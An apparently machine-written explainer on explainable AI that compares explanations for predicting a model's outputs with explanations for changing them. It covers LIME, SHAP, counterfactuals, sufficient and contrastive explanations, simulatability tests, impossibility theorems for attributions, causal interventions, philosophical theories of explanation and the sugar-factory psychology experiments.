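# Explanations for predicting a model and explanations for controlling it

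## What does it mean to predict a model, and what does it mean to control it?

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to give people explanations, meaning information about why or how an AI model produces its outputs. People want explanations for two broad purposes. Some need to predict the model, which means knowing in advance what it will output. Others need to control what happens by altering an input to change the output, overruling the output, repairing the model, or intervening in its internal activity while it runs. Whether an explanation that is good for one purpose is also good for the other depends on what each person has to know.

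Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a woman who earns £30,000 a year. To get the loan, she only needs to know a change she can make that would reverse the decision. A clerk at the same bank has to predict which applications will fail, so he needs a pattern that holds across many applicants, even if none of them can act on it. If the model refuses nearly everyone under 21, for example, the clerk can use age to predict refusals, although applicants can't change their age. An engineer who suspects a fault needs to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a customer number that happened to correlate with repayment in the training data, and where she could remove that reliance.

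*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar bank example, with a slightly different set of people. The loan officer wants to see earlier applicants who resemble the current one, the refused applicant wants to know a few factors to change, and the executive wants a simple approximation of the whole model, to check that the model's recommendations are generally reasonable.

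### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the two best-known methods. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words at random, and runs the model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as the explanation.

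The other method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the model's average output, brings in the features of the input one at a time, and records how far the expected output moves at each step. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages each feature's movement over all possible orders. The numbers then add up exactly from the average output $\phi_0$ to the actual one:

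$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

If the model is a weighted sum of independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. So the applicant can learn that her income lowered her score, compared with the average person in the data, and still not know how much more she would have to earn.

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly by describing a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who wanted explanations that help people act and that a company can give without disclosing the logic of its model. Their ideal is the smallest change that produces the desired result. They add that several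 different counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one alone, since the closest may involve something she cannot change.

The law has not settled on either form. US lenders must give a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the decision, in practice up to four. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that these reasons need not show what would reverse the decision. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The official guidance suggests picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Neither method measures how far the applicant was from approval. Barocas and colleagues regard principal reasons as a justification of the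 decision and counterfactuals as guidance for the next attempt.

European law leans a little further towards guidance. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a case in which a telephone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It adds that it "could" be appropriate to explain how far different data would have led to a different result.

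Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are more exact notions related to counterfactuals. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose change can alter the output. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) includes two corresponding questions in a list prepared for interviews with 20 designers at IBM. "How to still be this" is about what may vary without affecting the outcome, and "How to be that" is about what must vary to get another one. An answer to the first question would be more useful to the clerk, and an answer to the second would be more useful to the applicant.

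Other explanations contain no list of features. A worked example shows a similar case and what the model did with it, as for the loan officer above. A language model can write out its reasons in ordinary sentences, but these aren't guaranteed to be faithful, meaning that they match what the model actually does. Researchers can also describe internal features by finding a recurring pattern in the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output, and giving it a name such as "talk of debt".

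### Testing prediction

Simulatability is how accurately people can predict a model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, named the two tests that researchers use to measure it. One is forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if a model refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, the correct prediction is "refused".

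LIME explanations often include the model's predicted probability, so a person who sees the explanation of the case she has to predict can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore kept the explained cases separate from the test cases. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations, predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations added, and then predicted again. The score is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of prediction. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that participants could not do well just by guessing the true label.

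When a model outputs a number, researchers can measure how far a person's prediction is from that number instead of marking it right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people what price a model would predict for a New York apartment and measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction.

Researchers now run counterfactual simulation by showing a person an input, the model's output and an explanation, then asking them to predict the output for a changed version of the input. Accuracy is again the usual score, but it is not enough for judging a model's written reasons, because these often give the reader no basis for a prediction. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim and gives as its reason that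 all aquatic animals swim. A reader should infer that it will also answer yes for starfish, and if it answers no, the explanation was misleading. The reader can't infer anything about its answer for camels. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore measures both simulation precision, which is how well the reader's inferences agree with the model's behaviour, and simulation generality, which is how far the explanation applies beyond the input it came with.

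Many recent studies use a second language model in place of human readers, which is far cheaper than recruiting people. A fair test then compares this simulator's predictions with and without the explanation, as in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Even so, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can make their predictions without using the explanation, and their scores are at best indirect evidence about human readers.

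The term "counterfactual simulation" has also changed meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for a task in which a person says what must change for the model to give a desired output. This is a control task, because it is the problem the applicant faces. Hase and Bansal instead asked people to predict the model's output on inputs that someone else had already edited, because this scales better than asking people for creative edits. Later work has mostly kept their version.

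This test therefore falls between prediction and control. It is a prediction task, but someone trying to control the model needs its answers. If the applicant knew what the model would do at every income and every level of debt, she could choose a combination that gets her the loan. But she is given the changed input in the test, while in life she has to find it among many candidates and then make the change.

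### Testing control

Control has no single standard test, because there are several things a person can change, and success looks different for each.

An applicant has what researchers call recourse when she can change a model's input through her own actions and so get a better decision. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this kind of control in an experiment. Participants had three minutes to edit a hotel review to lower the confidence of a model that classifies reviews as genuine or fake, without altering the experience the review described. The study reports the percentage of reviews that flipped to the other class and the average fall in the model's confidence, alongside simulation accuracy. Arora and colleagues added the editing task because predicting a model is hard after only a few examples. A person may not understand how all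 the factors combine, but may have learned one or two associations that she can use in an edit.

Changing a person's circumstances is harder than editing text, however. Barocas and colleagues note that an applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her length of employment, which the model may count against her.

A loan officer who can overrule a model can change how its output is used, but not the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how people use a model's output in two ways. Deviation is the gap between the model's prediction and the person's final estimate. Weight of advice is how far a person moves from her initial estimate towards the model's prediction after seeing it. Neither measure is good or bad in itself, because moving towards the model is right when the model is right and over-reliance when it is wrong. A study therefore also has to check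 the quality of the final decisions.

The engineer changes the training data or the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, EluciDebug, which sorts email. It displays the words that count towards "work" or "personal", and the user can raise or lower the importance of each word directly. A repair can be judged by comparing accuracy before and after, provided it is measured on the right data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and it scored 94% on examples held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The held-back examples contained the same accidental clues, so fixing the fault could even have lowered the score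 on them.

Finally, a researcher can change the model's internal activity while it runs, which is called steering. Researchers usually measure how far the intended behaviour shifts. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also ask them to check that unrelated behaviour stays the same and that the method beats simpler ones, such as rewording the instructions or training the model a little more. A claim that an explanation is "good for control" therefore means little until we know which of these things people were trying to change.

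### How researchers came to separate the aims

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He distinguished several meanings, including simulatability, which he defined more strictly than people do today. He required that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A very large linear model fails this standard even though its form is simple. Lipton separated simulatability from decomposability, where each part of a model has an intuitive meaning, and from explanations produced after the fact, which can be useful without revealing how the model works. He also listed what people hoped to gain from interpretability, including trust, causal knowledge and fair decisions, and observed that little of the published work helped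 anyone contest a decision.

Lipton's paper also gives an example of control without much understanding. Borrowers can raise their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, even though this doesn't change their ability to repay.

A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim used this separation to propose a programme of experiments. They imagined a table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and people's performance in the cells. On this view, the best explanation depends on the task. They suggested that a task's requirements would vary with the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user wants the general pattern or the reason for one decision.

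Teso and colleagues argue that the same explanations contribute to both understanding and control, and that understanding supports control because people who have seen where a model goes wrong can give it better corrections. *Position* (2026) draws a weaker link. It accepts that control may be impossible without explanations, but argues that an explanation can be informative without providing a well-defined way to intervene.

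Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by that link. They call the work actionable if it yields insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability research, and they define an action as a decision that people would not otherwise have made. Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action does any good, which even a concrete proposal may lack.

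Orgad and colleagues begin their case for judging interpretability research by its actionability with the field's incentives. New methods in other branches of machine learning must beat benchmarks, while an interpretability paper can succeed on novelty alone. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. They also argue that acting on a finding tests it stringently, because acting on an artefact of the analysis is unlikely to work. The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful, so curiosity should guide research. Orgad and colleagues accept this for exploratory work and ask only that the field keep track of what its findings make possible.

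Their definition of actionability covers more than control of the model. One action they list is forecasting where a model will fail and passing those cases to another method, which is acting on the prediction itself.

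## Does knowing what a model will do tell you how to change it?

Anyone who can predict a model's output for every possible input can also find an input that produces the output she wants, by trying inputs until one works. On this argument, being able to predict a model is enough to control it. For example, an applicant with a complete table of the bank's decisions could find her own row, marked "refused", and read through similar rows until she found one marked "approved".

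The argument holds only for someone with a complete table and enough time to search it. Twenty yes/no features make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. At ten seconds per output, a person would need about four months of nonstop work to predict them all. She can shorten the search if she only wants small changes, since there are 20 ways to change one feature, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three. She would still need 1,350 predictions to be sure that no change of up to three features works.

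Most people also know only part of the rule. The clerk who has noticed that the bank refuses nearly everyone under 21 can predict those refusals without knowing what would get a 30-year-old approved. Or he may know a rule that works only for the kinds of applicant he has seen. If everyone with a long employment record has also had a high income, he can predict approvals from employment alone, until somebody applies with a long record and low pay. People trying to change a decision tend to produce such unusual combinations, because they alter one thing and leave the rest.

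An engineer who wants to change a model itself needs to know how it gets from inputs to outputs, and a table of inputs and outputs doesn't show that. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has at least two of three advantages. One program could count the advantages and approve if there are at least two. Another could check each possible pair and approve if the applicant has both advantages in any of them. The two programs agree on every input. But if the bank decides to require all three advantages, the engineer only has to change one number in the counting program, while she has to rewrite the pair-checking program. If the bank instead wants to stop approving people whose only advantages are a high income and long employment, she can delete one check from the pair-checking program, but the counting program has no such check to delete.

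### Reasons for a decision and ways to change it

Suppose the three advantages are a high income, no debts and long employment, and the applicant has none of them. "Low income and debts" is then a sufficient reason for the refusal. An applicant with both has at most one advantage, so the bank refuses her however long she has been in her job. The clerk can use this reason to predict the decision for every such applicant. But if our applicant only raises her income, she has one advantage, and the bank still refuses her.

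The full lists for this applicant are short:

| Sufficient reasons for the refusal | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| Low income and debts | Change income and debts |
| Low income and short employment | Change income and employment |
| Debts and short employment | Change debts and employment |

The same pairs of features appear in both columns only because of this particular rule, and they mean different things in each. Each pair on the left guarantees a refusal if neither feature changes, while each pair on the right gets an approval if both features change.

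The two lists are connected, because to reverse the decision the applicant must break every sufficient reason by changing at least one value in each. Raising her income breaks the two reasons that mention income, but her debts and short employment are still enough for a refusal. Raising her income and clearing her debts breaks all three. Conversely, guaranteeing a refusal requires holding fixed at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, because otherwise all the features in one of those explanations could change and reverse the decision.

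A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the sufficient reasons for any single decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A full list of either is therefore enough to calculate the other.

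A single item from a list doesn't allow this. Suppose another bank approves anyone with either a high income or no debts. "Low income and debts" is a sufficient reason for a refusal there too, and the only one, but either raising her income or clearing her debts would be enough to get the applicant the loan. She can't tell from a letter giving low income and debts as the reason which of the two situations she is in.

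People rarely get the full list because it is too long. Ignatiev and colleagues computed every explanation for every case in six datasets, using models made of many small decision trees. For the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset, there were on average 59 sufficient reasons and 67 contrastive explanations per person. The program listed them all in about 17 seconds per person, but an applicant won't read 59 reasons. The contrastive explanations tended to be smaller than the sufficient reasons and often named only one feature, which Ignatiev and colleagues consider an advantage for human readers. If changing one feature alone can alter the output, that feature must appear in every sufficient reason.

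*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a feature appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation. The clerk and the applicant therefore have the same features to consider, but they need different combinations of them.

The duality, however, covers changes to any other output, not to a particular one. If a bank can approve an application, refuse it or send it to a human officer, a contrastive explanation may only show the applicant how to get sent to the officer. Ignatiev and colleagues treat reaching a particular output as a separate question. The duality also doesn't account for whether the applicant can make the change.

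### A feature that helped may not help more

Feature attributions are further from what the applicant needs. SHAP gives each feature a Shapley value, using a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. These values don't always match the lists above, even on which features matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for models with yes/no inputs and outputs, a feature that appears in no sufficient reason can get a larger Shapley value than one that does.

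The more basic problem is that an attribution compares the actual input with some reference cases, while a person who wants to change the output needs to know what happens if she moves from where she is. Suppose a model scores people by how many credit accounts they have, and the best number is five:

$$f(x) = -(x-5)^2$$

A customer has six accounts, so her score is −1. The reference cases are two other customers, one with two accounts and one with eight. Each of them scores −9, so the average is −9. There is only one feature, so it gets the whole difference between her score and the average:

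$$\phi = f(6) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(2)+f(8)\big) = -1 - (-9) = +8$$

The attribution is correct. Having six accounts makes her score 8 points higher than the average for the other two customers. But if she concludes that accounts are good for her score and opens a seventh, her score falls from −1 to −4. Closing one of her six accounts instead would raise it to 0. The attribution also depends on who the reference customers are. If both had five accounts, the attribution would be −1, even though neither she nor the model had changed.

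*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gave the original example of this kind, in which a person is at the peak of the curve. Her attribution is +2, but any change to her value lowers her score. She may know that her value is above average and infer that raising it further would improve her score.

Their argument covers models that multiply their features together, as well as curves with a peak. If the features are independent and have an average of zero, SHAP divides such a model's output equally among them, whatever their values. For example, if two features have values 0.5 and 8, the output is 4 and each feature gets 2. Raising the smaller value by one would add 8 to the output, while raising the larger by one would add only 0.5, but the equal attributions don't show this difference.

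Kumar and colleagues argue that choosing a different reference case, such as someone who got the loan, doesn't solve the problem. A Shapley value averages the effects of many steps, and changing one of the applicant's values to the successful person's value is only one of them, so the average doesn't correspond to any particular action.

Attributions do show which way to change a feature in one important case, the linear model. Anyone who knows how far the feature is from its average can divide its attribution by that distance to get its weight. This may be partly why people expect attributions to be useful for guidance.

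### How general the problem is

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that doesn't depend on these examples, which a defender of SHAP could call contrived. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would have got on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that averages the model's slope along the straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

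The theorem concerns someone who sees the attribution and has to decide between two possibilities about the model near her input, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. It needs two assumptions:

- Some of the reference cases must lie outside the neighbourhood she is asking about.
- The family of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and follow joined-up straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, and linear models don't.

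Under these assumptions, whatever rule she uses to interpret the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is her chance of answering "falls" when the output falls, and specificity is her chance of answering "rises" when it rises. Each is taken for the model on which her rule does worst. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which reaches the limit.

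The proof works by changing the model far from the input. In the credit accounts example, we can keep the scores between five and seven accounts and change only the scores at two and eight. Changing both to −1 lowers the attribution for having six accounts from +8 to 0, and changing both to +7 lowers it to −8. In every version, opening a seventh account lowers the customer's score by 3 points. We could also build a model in which a seventh account raises the score and the attribution is still +8. Any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the input, so we can't infer that behaviour from the attribution.

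This worst-case result shows that no way of reading attributions works for every model in the family, but one might still work for models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every case. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME and the slope itself, did much better on some of the table datasets but were also close to guessing on images.

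The experiment may be a little unfair to SHAP because it treated a larger attribution as evidence that raising the feature would increase the output. Even in a linear model, this is wrong for anyone below the average. For example, a low income counts against an applicant, but raising it would help her. Someone who also considered whether the applicant was above or below the average might have done better on the tables. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, since it allows any way of interpreting the attribution.

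The mistake can matter outside banking. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero doesn't establish this, because a feature can have an attribution of zero even when small changes to it strongly affect the model's output. To test whether ordinary users make such errors, researchers have given people SHAP or LIME explanations and asked them "what if" questions.

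Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a seventh account helps, one calculates the score with seven accounts. Harder questions take more runs. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than its inputs, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features could move the output by more than 1%. If it could, about 20,000 runs would give a 90% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach has the same weakness as searching the table of decisions. It also requires access to the model, which the bank has and the applicant usually doesn't.

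### Seeing a value and setting it

Prediction and control can also require different probabilities. P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome Y among cases where we observe X. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X and leaves everything else as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation.

A feature can be a good predictor of a model's decisions even if changing it has no effect on them. Suppose a model approves every applicant with a high income, refuses everyone else, and ignores length of employment. Half of all applicants have a high income, but among those with long employment the share is 90%. A clerk who knows only that an applicant has long employment should therefore expect approval with a probability of 0.9. But if the clerk picked an application at random and changed the employment field to "long", the probability of approval would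 stay at 0.5, because the model ignores that field.

The formulas differ in one term. If *z* stands for the model's other inputs,

$$P(Y \mid x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Observing an input *x* changes what we should believe about the other inputs in a way that setting *x* doesn't. This difference disappears when someone can see every input, because they have none left to infer. A clerk who has the whole form and knows the model's rule can use the same knowledge to predict the decision and to change it.

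This distinction arises in SHAP because the method adds features one at a time and requires an assumption about those not yet added. Observational Shapley values fill in the missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones, while interventional Shapley values fill them in without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but approximated it with the interventional version because the observational one is difficult to compute.

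*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the approximation is right and the definition is wrong. In its example, a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, that always match, and it outputs the value of the first. Both values are equally common, so the average output is ½. Suppose both inputs are 1. Under the observational method, if we learn the second input before the first, we can infer that the first is also 1, so the expected output rises from ½ to 1. If we already know the first input, learning the second doesn't change the expected output. The second input's credit is the average of these two changes, ½ and 0, which is ¼. That is half of the total credit, although the model never uses the second input. The interventional method gives it no credit.

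Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think that interventional and observational Shapley values each have their place. Interventional values are "true to the model", because only features that the model uses can get credit, while observational values are "true to the data", because they share credit among correlated features. In one experiment with records from LendingClub, a lending website, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced the top ones, one at a time, with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

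The ranking was bound to do well on this test. The model was linear, so a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the model's score from replacing that feature with its average, and the test made those same replacements. The experiment illustrates what interventional values measure, but it doesn't show that they would help an actual applicant, who can't simply adopt the average value of the top-ranked feature.

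Their other experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues chose 40 genes at random, generated an artificial drug response from them, and trained a linear model to predict it. This time the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes. The model tended to use one gene from each group of similar ones, sometimes the wrong one, and the observational ranking helped by spreading the credit across the group. But here the researchers wanted to learn about the biology, not to change the model's output.

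Kumar and colleagues find problems with both methods. Interventional values require running the model on impossible inputs. For instance, if one feature is the product of two others, filling in values independently breaks that relation and creates cases the model has learned nothing about. Other researchers have exploited this by building models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair. Observational values avoid impossible inputs, but they require a model of how all the features are related, and they can change when someone adds a redundant copy of a feature, even if every prediction stays the same.

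Even interventional values describe only a change to what somebody types into the model. Janzing and colleagues explicitly separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers the model receives, and make no assumption about how the characteristics affect each other. The applicant needs to know about those effects, because changing jobs to raise her income also shortens her length of employment. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version for such cases, in which a feature also gets credit for effects it has through other features. Using it requires knowing what causes what. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the methods as a source of controversy.

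Correlated features cause another problem when a bank retrains its model. If two features carry nearly the same information, the trained model may rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to a single model, stable across retraining, and free of ties. Even with the same data and design, the order of two features can flip in up to half of the retrained models. A clerk may hardly notice, because either feature predicts the decision about equally well, but an applicant who has spent a year improving one of them could find that the new model relies on the other.

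The distinction between seeing and setting also applies to a model's internal activity. *Position* uses Pearl's three levels of causal question to sort claims about language models, with refusals of harmful requests as its example. At the lowest level, researchers find that a pattern of activity goes along with refusals, so they can predict a refusal from it. At the second level, they change the activity and see whether the model refuses more often. At the highest level, they ask what change in activity would have made the model refuse a particular request that it wrongly answered. Evidence at one level doesn't justify claims at a higher one. If an earlier part of the model affects both the pattern and the refusal, the pattern can predict refusals well even though changing it doesn't affect them.

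### What philosophers think explanations are for

Philosophers argued about how explanation relates to prediction and control long before anyone tried to explain AI models. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions beforehand. In one of their examples, a thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms first and expands, making more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Someone who knew these laws and conditions in advance could have predicted the drop and the rise.

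On this view, explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. They expected control to follow, since the same laws let us anticipate events and, to some extent, control changes around us. Hempel's later *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* opens with the same pair of aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's phrase "nomic expectability" for what the theory requires of an explanation, which is that the laws gave us reason to expect the event.

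A sufficient reason fits this theory well. The rule is that the bank refuses everyone with a low income and debts. The applicant has both, so it follows logically that the bank refuses her.

The standard objection is that some deductions predict without explaining. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall, and shortening the shadow wouldn't shorten the pole. Salmon's own example is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Someone who knew about the pills but didn't know that men can't become pregnant would have predicted the outcome correctly. But the pills aren't the reason for it, and he still wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

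James Woodward's interventionism responds to cases like these by tying explanation to control. As Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) describe the view in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, explaining an outcome means giving someone the means to answer questions about how it would have differed if things had been different. The differences must come from an intervention that changes one thing and leaves everything else alone except for the effects of that change. The shadow does not explain the pole on this view, because changing the shadow leaves the pole as it was. A good explanation of a model, on Woodward's view, would help with counterfactual simulation, which involves the same kind of question, and would show the applicant which changes make a difference.

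But a model with 20 features allows more than a million such questions, and an explanation can help with only a few of them. Harding and colleagues point out that interventionism leaves open which ones matter most. Their answer is that it depends on what the listener is going to do. They assume a listener who is unsure how things work and has to choose an action, and they measure an explanation by how much better he can expect to do after hearing it:

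$$\text{Goodness} = \text{expected reward with the explanation} - \text{expected reward without it}$$

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether such fires need only thatch, only drought, both, or either one. In fact they need both. Alice can truthfully answer "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought". Each answer rules out one of Bob's four possibilities, so the two are equally informative. But Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof, so the answer about the thatch is more useful to him.

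Putting numbers into their formulas shows how large the difference is. Suppose Bob takes Alice's words literally, starts out thinking the four possibilities are equally likely, and usually but not always picks the option that looks better. With their payoffs and a moderate setting for how reliably he chooses, he makes the right decision, replacing the roof, 62% of the time if he hears nothing. This rises to 73% if he hears about the thatch but falls to 58% if he hears about the drought, because the drought answer rules out the possibility that thatch was the only cause but not the possibility that drought was. So a true and informative explanation can make someone slightly worse at the decision he faces.

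Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener has to decide, so Harding and colleagues propose a general-purpose stand-in for that decision, the manipulation game. The listener imagines various ways the situation might have been, picks one factor, and scores whenever changing it would change the outcome. This makes control the default purpose of an explanation. But their measure would work equally well if the game rewarded correct predictions instead, and a different explanation could then be best.

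Other philosophers object that this confuses explaining with communicating. Harding and colleagues quote Michael Strevens, who compares the conventions of communication to the atmosphere that distorts an astronomer's view of the stars. He thinks they are worth studying only so that we can see past them to the explanatory facts. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Harding and colleagues also require an explanation to cite real causes. They discuss a fatal road accident that a doctor attributes to bleeding, a lawyer to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall bushes at the turning. Each describes the part of the same chain of causes that their audience can use. By the same reasoning, the bank could tell the clerk that low income and debts always lead to a refusal, and tell the applicant that she has to change two things.

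## Do people learn different things by predicting a system and by operating it?

Since the 1970s psychologists have studied how people learn to run small simulated systems whose rules they don't know. The best-known system, a sugar factory, comes from Berry and Broadbent's *On the relationship between task performance and associated verbalizable knowledge* (1984). On each turn the learner, who plays the manager, hires between 100 and 1,200 workers and then sees how much sugar the factory produces. Her target is 9,000 tons.

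If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* is the output in thousands of tons, the factory follows the equation

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + N_t$$

The noise term *N* is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the output stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. Because of the noise, any output within 1,000 tons of the target counts as a hit.

The factory is hard to control because, for a given workforce, a higher output on one turn lowers the output on the next. Suppose it has just made 6,000 tons, and the manager hires 900 workers because she wants 9,000 tons. Ignoring the noise, she gets 12,000. If she keeps the 900 workers, she gets 6,000, then 12,000 again. The right number of workers is a tenth of the average of the last output and the target in tons, so she should have hired 700 or 800. People improve with practice, but slowly. In Dienes and Fahey's *The role of implicit memory in controlling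 a dynamic system*, 20 volunteers hit the target an average of 8 times in their first 40 turns and 13 times in the next 40.

Berry and Broadbent also gave their learners a questionnaire. A typical question was how much the factory would produce if it had just made 6,000 tons with 600 workers and the manager now hired 900. Running the factory is a control task, and the questionnaire tests forward simulation, with a factory in place of an AI model. People who had learned to run the factory reasonably well answered poorly, and the better managers tended to give worse answers. Nine of the ten correlations between the two scores were negative, with an average of −0.31 (−1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other). Only one of the ten was statistically significant by itself.

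Broadbent and his colleagues concluded that people learn in two ways. They can learn deliberately, which produces knowledge they can report, or they can passively absorb which things go together, which produces knowledge they can use but not put into words. If controlling a system depended on passive learning, a verbal explanation might help people predict the system without helping them run it.

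### What a good manager doesn't see

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation, that good managers do worse on the questionnaire because they have seen fewer combinations of output and workforce. The 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces make 144 combinations. A manager who reaches 9,000 tons and stays there keeps seeing the same few, while a poor manager sees many more. The questionnaire draws on all 144, so the poor manager is more likely to have seen the ones it covers. This explanation does not require a separate, unconscious kind of learning.

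To test this, Buchner and colleagues had 38 students run the factory for two blocks of 30 turns and then answer 12 questions. In the second block, students who hit the target more often had seen fewer different combinations (a correlation of −0.40), and students who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly (0.37). They correctly answered 56% of the questions about combinations they had seen and 39% of the others.

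However, the correlation between running the factory well and answering well was only −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Buchner and colleagues think this is because their account doesn't apply to everyone. A student who learns nothing will do badly on both tests, and one who works out the equation will do well on both. When the researchers used a statistical method to separate out ten students of these two types, the correlation among the other 28 was −0.73. That figure is partly a product of the method, which sorted students by the same two scores. The number of combinations each student had met is better evidence, because the method didn't use it. Among the 28, its correlation with running the factory well strengthened to −0.67, and its correlation with answering well strengthened to 0.64.

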